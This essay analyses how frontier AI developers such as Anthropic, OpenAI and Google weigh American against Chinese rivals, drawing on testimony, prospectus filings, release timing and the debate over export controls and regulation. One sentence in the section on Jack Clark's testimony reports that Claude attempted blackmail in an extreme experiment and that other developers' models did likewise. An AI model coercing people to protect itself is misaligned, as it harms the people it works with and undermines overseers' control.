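# How frontier AI developers see domestic and foreign rivals, and what this means for the AI race

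## Who competes with whom in frontier AI?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the best capability available at the time. Training such a model takes sought-after researchers and data centres full of specialised chips, so the field is small. In late 2026 it consists mostly of five American companies and about as many Chinese ones, with a few elsewhere. A developer decides how fast to build, and how long to hold a model back for safety work, based partly on who it thinks will overtake it in the meantime. These rivals may be domestic or foreign, and American executives and politicians often describe the foreign ones as arms of a hostile state.

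### The developers

The American developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude and was founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021; Google, which makes Gemini; Meta, which owns Facebook; and xAI, which makes Grok and belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Weber and Renbarger (2025) described a "wide-open competition" among these five in *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap*. The field has since become less even. One commentator, Pejic (2026), counts only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as recent leaders in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, and argues that Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 will leave OpenAI too short of capital to keep up. OpenAI was still releasing new models that month, however. In *AI #196*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) mentions its Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 alongside Google's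 new Gemini Neon.

The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models), Zhipu, the e-commerce group Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), and the phone maker Xiaomi. Europe has Mistral, a French company that Weber and Renbarger classify as a national champion.

Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model on their own machines. Claude and ChatGPT are closed, and customers can use them only through their owners' services. A company or government can therefore cut off customers in another country from a closed model, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it.

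A domestic rival is a competing developer in the same country, under the same government, and a foreign rival is one in another country. For DeepSeek, Alibaba is a domestic rival and OpenAI is a foreign one. A state-backed project is a development effort that a government funds, directs or supplies. This is a separate distinction, because a foreign rival can be an ordinary commercial company and a domestic one can rely partly on government money. How far the Chinese developers are state projects therefore has to be judged from evidence, not from whether they are foreign.

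### What they compete for

*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) notes that the companies avoid the word "race" in public, then lists several races: to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), to AI that improves itself, and for talent, the best models and the best test scores. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*, no leading American developer has defined in a filing what winning would mean. Ranking first on a benchmark does not guarantee revenue, and a cheap model that businesses use may do badly on a reasoning test.

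A developer's rivals depend on what it is competing for. Anthropic is the easiest case to follow because it publicly disclosed much about its business when it sold shares in 2026.

Anthropic's main domestic competitor for business customers is OpenAI. Pejic cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Anthropic takes 55% of what enterprises spend on calling language models from their own software, close to double OpenAI's share. The estimate misses much of Google's business, since Google bundles AI into its office and cloud products. Among consumers, ChatGPT still leads, but Google is gaining on it. Anthropic also has a Chinese rival on price, Moonshot, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's flagship in October, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. At Vercel, a platform that routes requests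 to different companies' models, open models processed more than half of the text in August, up from 13% in April, while Anthropic kept nearly two-thirds of the spending. Those figures overstate what Chinese firms gained, since not every open model is Chinese, but they do show that a developer can lose business to weaker models.

Frontier developers compete with domestic rivals for investment. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) reported that whichever went first would gain an advantage in securing chips, data centres and staff. Anthropic went first, filing its prospectus (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026) on 26 October and listing on 19 November after raising $81 billion (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated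 Press report). Saini and Wang's *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in September that his company would not list that year, giving AI safety as a reason.

Some companies that invest in an AI developer also fund its rivals or compete with it themselves. Microsoft and Nvidia, two big backers of OpenAI, pledged $15 billion to Anthropic in November 2025, according to Mint's *Cracks are appearing in OpenAI’s dominant façade*. Google, whose Gemini competes with Claude for every kind of customer, owns shares in Anthropic, rents it computing power and resells its models. Google also plans to raise $80 billion, which Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) cited as a reason Anthropic's lead might not last.

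In 2025, Meta was the rival to worry about in the competition for researchers, even though Pejic thinks its models carry little weight in the market. Mint's *Anthropic's quiet edge in the AI talent war* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, often made personal offers to leading staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple. According to Exame's *CEO da Anthropic diz que funcionários permanecem na empresa por 'missão'* (2026), the offers to Anthropic's staff were worth $100 million, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, claims that only two employees left directly for Meta.

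Some frontier AI developers buy computing power from their competitors. Anthropic rents it from SpaceX, which owns Grok, a rival to Claude. In May 2026 the price was $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). By October Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is in place, according to the prospectus quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Anthropic warned investors that the big cloud companies it depends on sell their own models and could favour them in pricing or access to computing capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It also named its reliance on TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of advanced chips, as a vulnerability.

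The last prize is a capability so powerful that whoever reaches it first stays ahead for good. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 and defined it as a technology sufficient for world domination. Sam Roggeveen's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, published by the Lowy Institute, quotes a letter by Dan Wang, who writes on Chinese technology, describing two routes to such an advantage. A very capable AI might cripple an adversary's military command by cyberattack, or it might improve itself, each version building a better one, until nobody else could catch up scientifically. Wang doubts that either would work, because Chinese developers are not years behind American ones. Unless the advantage was decisive at once, he thinks they would probably reach the same capability soon afterwards, much as other countries got the atomic bomb after the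 United States did. Roggeveen responds that being first with the bomb mattered a great deal in the Second World War and perhaps much less in the Cold War. He concludes that whether AI is a race depends on how powerful the technology will be and on which of those two situations the United States and China are in.

This disagreement affects how serious a threat a foreign rival appears to be. If a few months' lead can decide everything, a foreign rival eight months behind is a grave threat or no threat at all, depending on how much of that lead the leader gives up. If it cannot, whoever comes second loses money and prestige, as in ordinary business competition.

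### Two pictures of the rival

People commonly picture two kinds of rival motivating frontier AI developers. One is a domestic company that competes for the same engineers and may release a better model next month. The other is a state-backed foreign project, where the main concern is which political system gets the most powerful AI.

Anthropic's chief executive describes both foreign and commercial rivalry in a single essay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a halt to AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but he also calls a race to the bottom through commercial competition "very real". Commercial rivalry seems to dominate Anthropic's prospectus. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which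 AI systems build their successors. This is a blogger's paraphrase, and a prospectus has its own conventions, but it presents recursive self-improvement as decisive in competition between companies, a role one might have expected it to have only in discussions of geopolitics.

The remedy depends on which picture is right. If the first is right, a developer that wants more time for safety work needs the other American firms to slow down. If the second is right, their slowing down could be a mistake, and the remedy is to hold the foreign project back.

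### Race dynamics, leads and the binding rival

In a race dynamic, each developer fears that another will overtake it, so it builds faster or spends less on safety than it would alone, which gives the others the same reason to hurry. According to TechCentral.ie, Anthropic described its own exposure to this in its prospectus, warning investors that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious companies.

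Competition can also spread responsible practices. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of such a practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always take an interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top", but concedes that Anthropic's influence is strongest when it leads, and that a leader speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example pushes other firms to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, which is a bad trade if the best available practices are still inadequate.

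How much a developer can slow down depends on its lead, which is the time a follower would need to match its present capability. A lead measures only capability, so a company can have one and still be losing customers. According to WPXI, Amodei announced in November 2026 that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. He called the delay substantial, saying that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

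Suppose a developer is two months ahead of its closest domestic rival and eight months ahead of its closest foreign one. (A Commerce Department analysis put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*.) If the developer pauses while the others continue, the domestic rival catches up after two months and the foreign one after eight. A developer that wants only to stay ahead of everyone must therefore keep any delay under two months. The domestic firm is the binding rival, meaning the one whose expected progress limits how long the developer is willing to delay.

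The word "willing" matters because the rival that limits how long a developer will delay need not be the nearest one. A developer might accept being second to another American company for half a year but refuse to be second to a Chinese one for even a day. Its eight-month lead over the Chinese company would then limit its delay, rather than its two-month lead over the American one. Amodei's six weeks are shorter than either lead, so an observer cannot tell from the length of the delay alone which rival he had in mind.

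### Rules aimed abroad and rules at home

Governments can target either domestic or foreign rivals. Foreign-facing regulation, meaning rules aimed at developers abroad, comes in three main kinds. Export controls on chips restrict the sale of advanced AI processors, and the machines that make them, to buyers in another country. Bans on model access stop a developer from serving customers who are in certain countries or controlled by firms based there. Penalties for unauthorised distillation punish developers who train a model on the outputs of a stronger one without permission. Distillation makes catching up cheaper because a follower can put many questions to the leader's model, train on the answers, and gain part of its ability without repeating the work behind it.

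Anthropic told investors that nation-states or hackers they pay might break in and steal its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Domestic rules put the burden on the developer itself. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both backed a similar bill in Illinois, and that Anthropic argued for stricter export controls in the same week, so a company can support both kinds of rule. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage AI risk remain voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of them into law.

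A law like SB 53 can change what an American developer does because the developer must obey it. An export control on chips for China places no such obligation on Anthropic or OpenAI, so it can affect their timelines or safety work only indirectly, by changing what they expect a rival to achieve. In the earlier example, the developer leads its domestic rival by two months and its Chinese rival by eight. If tighter controls set the Chinese rival back another four months, the foreign lead grows to twelve, but the developer still can't delay more than two months without being overtaken at home. Slowing a foreign rival may therefore change little when a domestic one is closer. The foreign lead would set the limit instead if the developer minded losing to a foreign rival far more than to a domestic one, or if the American firms all agreed to slow down together.

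## Whom do American developers name as rivals, and to which audience?

American developers mostly name China as a rival when they address the government, and mostly name one another when they address investors or talk about customers. They often talk about their rivals in public, so these statements are the easiest place to look for signs of which rival they would most hate to lose to.

### What they tell the government

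American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Transformer article based on a forthcoming academic paper. That year, China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The same year, according to a New Yorker account cited in the article, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a crash programme to build artificial general intelligence, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. One official later concluded that Altman was using the claim as a sales pitch.

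Mark Zuckerberg made a similar argument to the Senate in 2018, when he testified after a political consultancy, Cambridge Analytica, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He called Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat" and argued that if the United States restricted work on technologies like facial recognition, it would fall behind competitors with different rules.

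In March 2025 OpenAI sent the Trump administration its comments on the planned AI Action Plan, a national AI strategy. Transformer counts more than 30 mentions of China in them, with at least one in every policy proposal. OpenAI cited competition with China to argue for building data centres faster, using more AI in government offices and loosening copyright rules on training data. It also warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Gilad Abiri compares this warning with Google's milder statement to the administration that there was a global competition and that policy would decide it. The measures OpenAI requested would all have helped Google and Anthropic about as much as OpenAI, so it could present them as good for the whole country, which it could hardly have done with a request for help against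 Google.

Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, told a House committee in June 2025 that the United States could win the race to build powerful AI, and that winning was "necessary but not sufficient" because the technology also had to be safe (*Testimony of Jack Clark*, 2025). He asked for stronger export controls on chips, more federal testing of AI models, wider use of AI by government agencies and a great deal of new electricity generation.

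Clark described DeepSeek in more detail than any other rival. Anthropic had run its own security tests on two versions of DeepSeek's R1 model and judged both to be about six months behind the American frontier when they were released. When Anthropic asked the newer version 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, the model refused four, while two Claude models refused 12 and 13. Clark volunteered that Claude had attempted blackmail in an extreme experiment, and that models from every major developer behaved similarly. He said America could manage that kind of risk at home but not in China. His testimony therefore presented OpenAI and Google as sharing Anthropic's problem, under a government that could do something about it.

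Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security and a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, went further that December. In *Statement for the Record* (2025), he told a Senate subcommittee that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to dominate critical technologies, and that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most important factor Washington could control. He asked senators to keep China from getting chips that perform nearly as well as Nvidia's best, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, and stop Chinese companies from renting computing power or using American models remotely.

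Chhabra also treated the other American developers as allies. He wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to use the best work of all of them and to keep several suppliers competing. In September 2025 Anthropic had stopped serving any majority Chinese-owned company, wherever it operated, and Chhabra said no other frontier developer had done as much. He then asked Congress and the administration to consider similar limits for the whole sector. But under such a rule, OpenAI and Google would have lost revenue from customers Anthropic had already given up.

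Neither Clark nor Chhabra chose China as the subject. Clark was speaking to the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and Chhabra at a hearing called "Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership". Any witness at such a hearing will talk about China, whatever worries the company most. OpenAI's submission is slightly better evidence of a company's own concerns, because the administration had asked about AI policy in general and OpenAI chose to bring China into every proposal.

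Companies that name the same foreign rival can also favor opposing policies toward it. In July 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, a category Chinese developers dominate. Google and OpenAI signed, although OpenAI had invoked China throughout its 2025 submission. Anthropic was the only frontier developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Amodei replied that Anthropic had never sought a ban on open-weight models, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* reports. His main fear was that authoritarian governments would build stronger AI than the United States, and he called the Chinese Communist Party "clearly the most capable threat". He wanted to ban industrial-scale distillation and the sale of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to Chinese AI companies.

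### What they say about customers

Developers make most of their claims to customers in private sales meetings. The closest public example is Amodei's interview with Bloomberg's editor-in-chief, John Micklethwait, at Davos in January 2026. According to a summary by Stellar Moments, Amodei said that Anthropic competes only with Google and OpenAI for business contracts, and that it had "almost never lost a deal to a Chinese model". TBPN Digest (2026) reports the same remark. Amodei added that Chinese models had never really caught up, and that DeepSeek had tuned its models for a short list of benchmarks.

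Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026) reports that in the same interview Amodei called such sales "crazy" and compared them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He thus described China as both no competition and a grave danger. The two claims are consistent if a chip shortage is holding Chinese developers back, and according to TBPN Digest, Amodei said those developers' own leaders admit that it is. On that view, Chinese developers compete weakly for customers today but would become dangerous if someone supplied them with advanced chips.

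The remark about deals is still thin evidence that Chinese developers take no business from Anthropic. A chief executive courting large companies has a reason to say that customers don't leave for a cheaper product. Companies that download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines may also never ask Anthropic for a bid, so Anthropic would not count them as lost deals. And he made the remark in January, before the use of open models surged on Vercel's platform. Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026) reports that another executive at Davos, the head of Google DeepMind, put the Chinese closer, describing their technology as just months behind America's.

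### What they tell investors

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus is the fullest account of competition that any of these companies has given investors. OpenAI plans to delay its listing until 2027, according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, so it has no public prospectus to compare with Anthropic's.

Commercially, Anthropic worries about cloud companies that sell their own models and developers that take fewer precautions. TechCentral.ie reports that it told investors the differences between advanced models might narrow, making it harder to charge more for Claude. According to NDTV Profit, it also warned that the rest of the industry might not adopt safety measures like its own, leaving risks that Anthropic could not remove alone. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators even if other developers don't, but it will slow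 down only if the whole industry does (thezvi).

The prospectus does mention China, but in other contexts. Anthropic says that hackers sponsored by the Chinese state manipulated its Claude Code tool in September 2025 to attack about 30 organisations. Chhabra had cited the same attack to the Senate as proof of what was at stake if the Communist Party caught up. In the prospectus, Anthropic uses it as an example of how people might misuse its product.

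Investors also get a different account of restrictions on Chinese customers. Chhabra had cited Anthropic's own ban as an example of putting national security ahead of profit. *The China Clause* by CTB with Zhou Zhou (2026) reports that investors read about risks to the business: future American rules might shrink Anthropic's market by stopping it from serving customers linked to China, and Beijing might retaliate by limiting access to American models.

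The prospectus also warns that tighter AI regulation in the West could let competitors in less regulated regions innovate and grow faster. Other companies make a similar argument against regulation, and Amodei had rejected a version of it a year earlier. The warning is weak evidence that Anthropic accepts the argument or worries much about these competitors, because shareholders can sue a company that leaves out a serious risk, and it loses little by including a remote one. Lawyers therefore include nearly everything, and nearly a third of the prospectus's 335 pages deals with risks, according to CBS News. Anthropic's description of its dependence on the cloud companies is more informative, because it covers contracts and named firms.

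### What they tell interviewers

Amodei gave his most explicit count of rivals in early 2025, just after DeepSeek released R1, to ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. He said that three to five US companies could already make models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company, DeepSeek, now could too. He named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as members of the US group, and Meta and xAI as possible members. Anthropic had watched DeepSeek for over a year as the Chinese company most likely to join them. He said Anthropic's main commercial competitors were whoever released strong models, with or without open weights, and that a model's strength accounted for 80 to 90% of how much it mattered as competition.

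Amodei also explained why he thinks about the two groups differently. One law can bind Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, so each can take precautions knowing that the others must take them too. Even the threat of a law helps, in his view, because a company that behaves well makes its careless competitors look like targets for a regulator. No such law covers both American and Chinese developers. He called their situation "Hobbesian international anarchy", after Thomas Hobbes, who described life without a common government as a war of all against all. He was willing to try cooperating with China but expected little from it without far stronger evidence that AI is dangerous.

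Shortly afterwards, Amodei told much the same story to foreign-policy specialists. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that DeepSeek was the first Chinese company to match the engineering of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and that this worried him. But the only race he described trying to avoid was a domestic one. Shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Anthropic held back its first version of Claude for about six months, partly because it did not want to set off a race. Amodei thinks the delay had real commercial costs.

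By February 2026 he had admitted to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that his company struggled to balance safety with commercial demands, according to *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

| Speaker | Date | Audience | Rival named | What the speaker wanted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, OpenAI | 2017 | US intelligence officials | A Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions in government funding | Transformer |
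| Zuckerberg, Facebook | 2018 | US Senate | Chinese technology companies | No limits on work such as facial recognition | Transformer |
| Amodei, Anthropic | Early 2025 | Podcast listeners | Three to five US companies, and DeepSeek | Tighter chip controls | ChinaTalk |
| OpenAI | March 2025 | Trump administration | The Chinese Communist Party | Data centres, government adoption, looser copyright rules | Transformer, Abiri |
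| Clark, Anthropic | June 2025 | House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party | China, especially DeepSeek | Chip controls, federal testing, government adoption, energy | Clark |
| Chhabra, Anthropic | December 2025 | Senate subcommittee | The Chinese Communist Party | Controls on chips, equipment and remote access | Chhabra |
| Amodei, Anthropic | January 2026 | Business press at Davos | Google and OpenAI for contracts, China for security | No advanced chips for China | Stellar Moments, Bloomberg |
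| Amodei, Anthropic | July 2026 | Public, during the dispute over open-weight models | Authoritarian governments, China's above all | Bans on chip sales and large-scale distillation | Hindustan Times |
| Anthropic | October 2026 | Investors | Cloud companies, less cautious developers, firms in less regulated regions | Capital | NDTV Profit, TechCentral.ie, CTB with Zhou Zhou |

### What a statement can show about belief

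A company equally worried about China and Google would still talk about China in Washington and about Google to investors. Officials can block chip exports or pay for power lines, but they can do little about Google releasing a better model next month. Investors hear about Google because it can take the company's customers this year. The table therefore doesn't show that executives talk about China to get what they want from Washington and name their real rivals to everyone else.

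A statement is better evidence of belief when the speaker repeats it to people who want to hear different things. By this standard, Amodei's statements are good evidence. He named American companies and China together on a podcast, before a foreign-policy audience and at Davos, and each time he described the companies as competitors for business and China as a threat to national security. Altman's 2017 claim is weak evidence. He made it to people he was asking for money, and at least one of them came to doubt it.

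Even a sincere statement may reveal nothing about a developer's timetable. Amodei may believe that a Chinese lead would be a catastrophe and still choose a release date by watching OpenAI, because OpenAI is the company likely to release something next month. In speeches, executives mostly describe the outcomes they fear. To learn which rival sets a company's pace, researchers have to look at how it responds to competitors' actions.

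This language also makes private Chinese companies sound like branches of the state. Chhabra speaks of "CCP AI models" when he means models made by Chinese companies. Clark argued that AI built under an authoritarian government will carry authoritarianism with it, whatever its builders prefer. Chhabra also said that Beijing can compel Chinese companies to share data and cooperate with the military. Even if he is right, that does not make those companies state-backed projects.

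### The China argument against regulation at home

Critics of the AI industry accuse it of invoking China to avoid regulation in the United States. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done", and called this an open secret in Washington.

There is a good deal of evidence that companies and investors use the argument this way. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made AI companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". A year later the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, ran advertisements about the race with China. Its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies and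 let China get ahead.

In August 2025 OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). Transformer reports that the PAC raised over $100 million to support AI-friendly candidates and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta set up two super PACs of its own.

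By September 2026 President Trump was making the argument too. He rejected calls for his administration to slow AI down, describing them as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Amodei had made one of those calls, although he warned in the same essay that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger.

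Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice," the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He does not dispute that there is a race, but he says giving up the rules would help only if three things were true, and he thinks all three are false. The lead gained by deregulating would have to last, regulation would have to slow companies down substantially, and the speed gained would have to make the country safer overall, after counting the harm that less careful AI does at home.

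Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. He sees no sense in giving up safety permanently for a lead that disappears within months. This argument is persuasive if AI is an ordinary industry, but it will not persuade someone who expects AI to give one side a decisive strategic advantage, because on that view the lead needs to last only until one side gains that advantage.

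His argument that regulation slows developers only slightly is weaker. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards helped to produce electric car makers such as Tesla and BYD. He acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental law. One review he cites found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. But a factory can fit a filter and keep selling the same product, whereas a model that a developer must hold back for three months may no longer be the best when it is released.

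The safety argument is the most important of the three. Abiri expects deregulation to make disinformation and cyberattacks easier first, then biological weapons, and eventually to leave nobody able to control the most powerful systems. These would harm American voters whichever country was ahead. His opponents can reply that American law does nothing about a Chinese model that answers questions about biological weapons, and Clark's test of R1 suggests that this is a real concern. That is a reason to address Chinese models as well, but it does not make unregulated American models any safer.

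Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the Transformer article, calls the story of two countries racing towards a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". He can accept that American and Chinese companies compete for customers and prestige. But he and his co-authors doubt that Beijing is racing to artificial general intelligence at all, and they note that its most comprehensive AI strategy never mentions the term. They think the story is dangerous partly because it could come true. If Americans rush because they believe China is rushing, they give the Chinese government a reason to rush too.

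Transformer gives one example of how that might happen. Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the United States released its AI Action Plan, which opens with a line about a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said the line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This single remark doesn't show that Chinese policy changed as a result. But if the prophecy does fulfil itself, a claim that was a sales pitch in 2017 could be accurate ten years later.

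Critics in China make a cruder version of the charge. In the Global Times article *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Amodei wants to restrict Chinese companies to protect Anthropic from their cheaper open models. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that a company raises its valuation by convincing people that its technology will decide the fate of nations. The Global Times is a state newspaper with its own reasons to oppose the controls. Officials in Beijing also invoke the foreign rival when it suits them. According to WYSO, one senior security official accused "certain nations", meaning the United States, of using their advantage in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere.

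### How well the charge fits

The charge fits some speakers much better than others. Andreessen Horowitz and the American Edge Project used China to argue against rules for American companies. Anthropic uses China mainly to argue for rules on Chinese companies, and it has also supported rules at home. In a statement Anthropic published in late 2025, Amodei said the company had opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate voted down 99 to 1, and had backed California's SB 53. He responded to the argument that state laws would give China the lead by saying that the real risk was filling Chinese data centres with American chips.

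Some of what Anthropic asks for would cost it money, which is usually a sign of sincerity. Amodei said that refusing to serve companies controlled from China meant giving up significant short-term revenue, though he gave no figure. Most of Anthropic's other requests cost it much less. Nvidia, not Anthropic, loses sales when Washington blocks a chip shipment. A ban on distillation would protect Claude from imitators. SB 53 requires Anthropic to publish the kind of safety policy that it says it was the first in the industry to adopt. Supporting domestic rules was therefore no great sacrifice, but it is still evidence against the idea that Anthropic talks about China to avoid them.

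Transformer's article also criticizes Anthropic, describing Amodei as a key figure in spreading the idea that the United States must reach powerful AI first and in promoting the export controls that followed. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic, so its funding is unlikely to explain the criticism.

Both sides of the debate about China have a financial interest, so pointing to that interest cannot settle who is right. Nvidia calls export controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world, a policy that would also let Nvidia sell more chips. The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among others, has lobbied against tighter controls.

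Amodei accepts part of the case against regulation. When ChinaTalk asked him about racing in early 2025, he raised the objection that China will jump ahead if America slows itself down, and called it "absolutely correct". A few months later he dismissed the claim that state laws would give China the lead. These views are consistent, because the strength of the objection depends on how much delay a particular law causes. It is weak against SB 53, since publishing a safety protocol takes a large company very little time, but would be stronger against a law that kept finished models off the market for months.

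## Whose moves do American developers respond to?

American developers respond mainly to one another, judging by their release dates, their prices and a few leaked memos. The clearest exceptions involve Chinese open-weight models. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI promised to bring releases forward. Later that year it published its own open-weight models, partly because of Chinese competition.

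An AI company can move a launch by a few hours, cut a price within days and reassign staff within weeks, but it needs months to train a new frontier model. A company that launches a model two days after a rival does must have built it before the rival's launch. That launch can have affected only the new model's launch date, its price or the last round of testing.

The table lists the main cases since 2024. Most of the release dates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models.

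| Rival's move | Response | Delay | Evidence that the rival was the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google holds its developer conference, 14 May 2024 | OpenAI launches GPT-4o, 13 May | One day ahead | A press report that executives wanted to launch first |
| DeepSeek releases R1, 20 January 2025 | OpenAI releases o3-mini, 31 January | 11 days | Altman promised earlier releases in a post about R1 |
| Chinese developers release R1 and other open-weight models, 2025 | OpenAI releases its gpt-oss open-weight models, 5 August 2025 | Over six months after R1 | Altman said Chinese models were a factor |
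| Meta hires OpenAI researchers, June 2025 | OpenAI reviews its pay | Days | An internal memo about the departures |
| Google releases Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | Altman declares a "code red", 1 December; OpenAI releases GPT-5.2, 11 December | 13 and 23 days | Press accounts of an internal memo |
| Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February | Minutes | Timing only |
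| Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | 2 days | Timing only |
| OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 at a lower price, 9 November | 67 days | A reporter's description |
| Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price, 17 November | 8 days | The price, and OpenAI's comparisons with Claude |

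### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek's R1 is an open-weight model that works through a problem in steps before answering. The Standard's *Sam Altman Praises DeepSeek R1 and Promises More From OpenAI* explains that stock markets fell around the world a week after R1's release because its popularity seemed to undermine the assumption that better AI needs ever more computing power. That evening, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman praised what R1 could do for its price and wrote, "We will pull up some releases", meaning that OpenAI would release some products earlier than planned. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* reprints the post.

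Four days later OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model that scores slightly above R1 on Epoch's capabilities index. But Altman had already announced on 17 January, three days before R1 came out, that o3-mini would ship in about two weeks, and it did. BGR guessed that the release he promised to bring forward was the larger o3 model, which OpenAI had unveiled in December and did not release until 16 April. According to Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better*, Altman also wrote that OpenAI would mostly carry on with its research roadmap. He had publicly promised to change his release dates because of a Chinese rival, but no release clearly came early as a result.

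Anthropic's most visible response to R1 was political. Amodei argued in interviews in early 2025 for tighter chip controls, which would slow DeepSeek down without making Anthropic any faster.

### The code red

Google provoked a stronger reaction ten months later. On 1 December 2025, 13 days after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a "code red". He asked for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and told staff to delay other projects, including autonomous agents and advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). In Fortune, Goldman (2025) attributes the alarm to Gemini 3 and to growing competition from companies including Anthropic and Meta. Google had declared a code red three years earlier, fearing that ChatGPT would threaten its search business.

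This is better evidence of a reaction than the post about R1. Altman wrote the memo for his employees, and OpenAI gave up expected revenue by delaying advertising. But the memo doesn't show OpenAI racing towards more powerful AI. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025), Altman wanted to improve ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation. These improvements would help OpenAI keep its users. He put off work on autonomous agents, which was arguably closer to the frontier.

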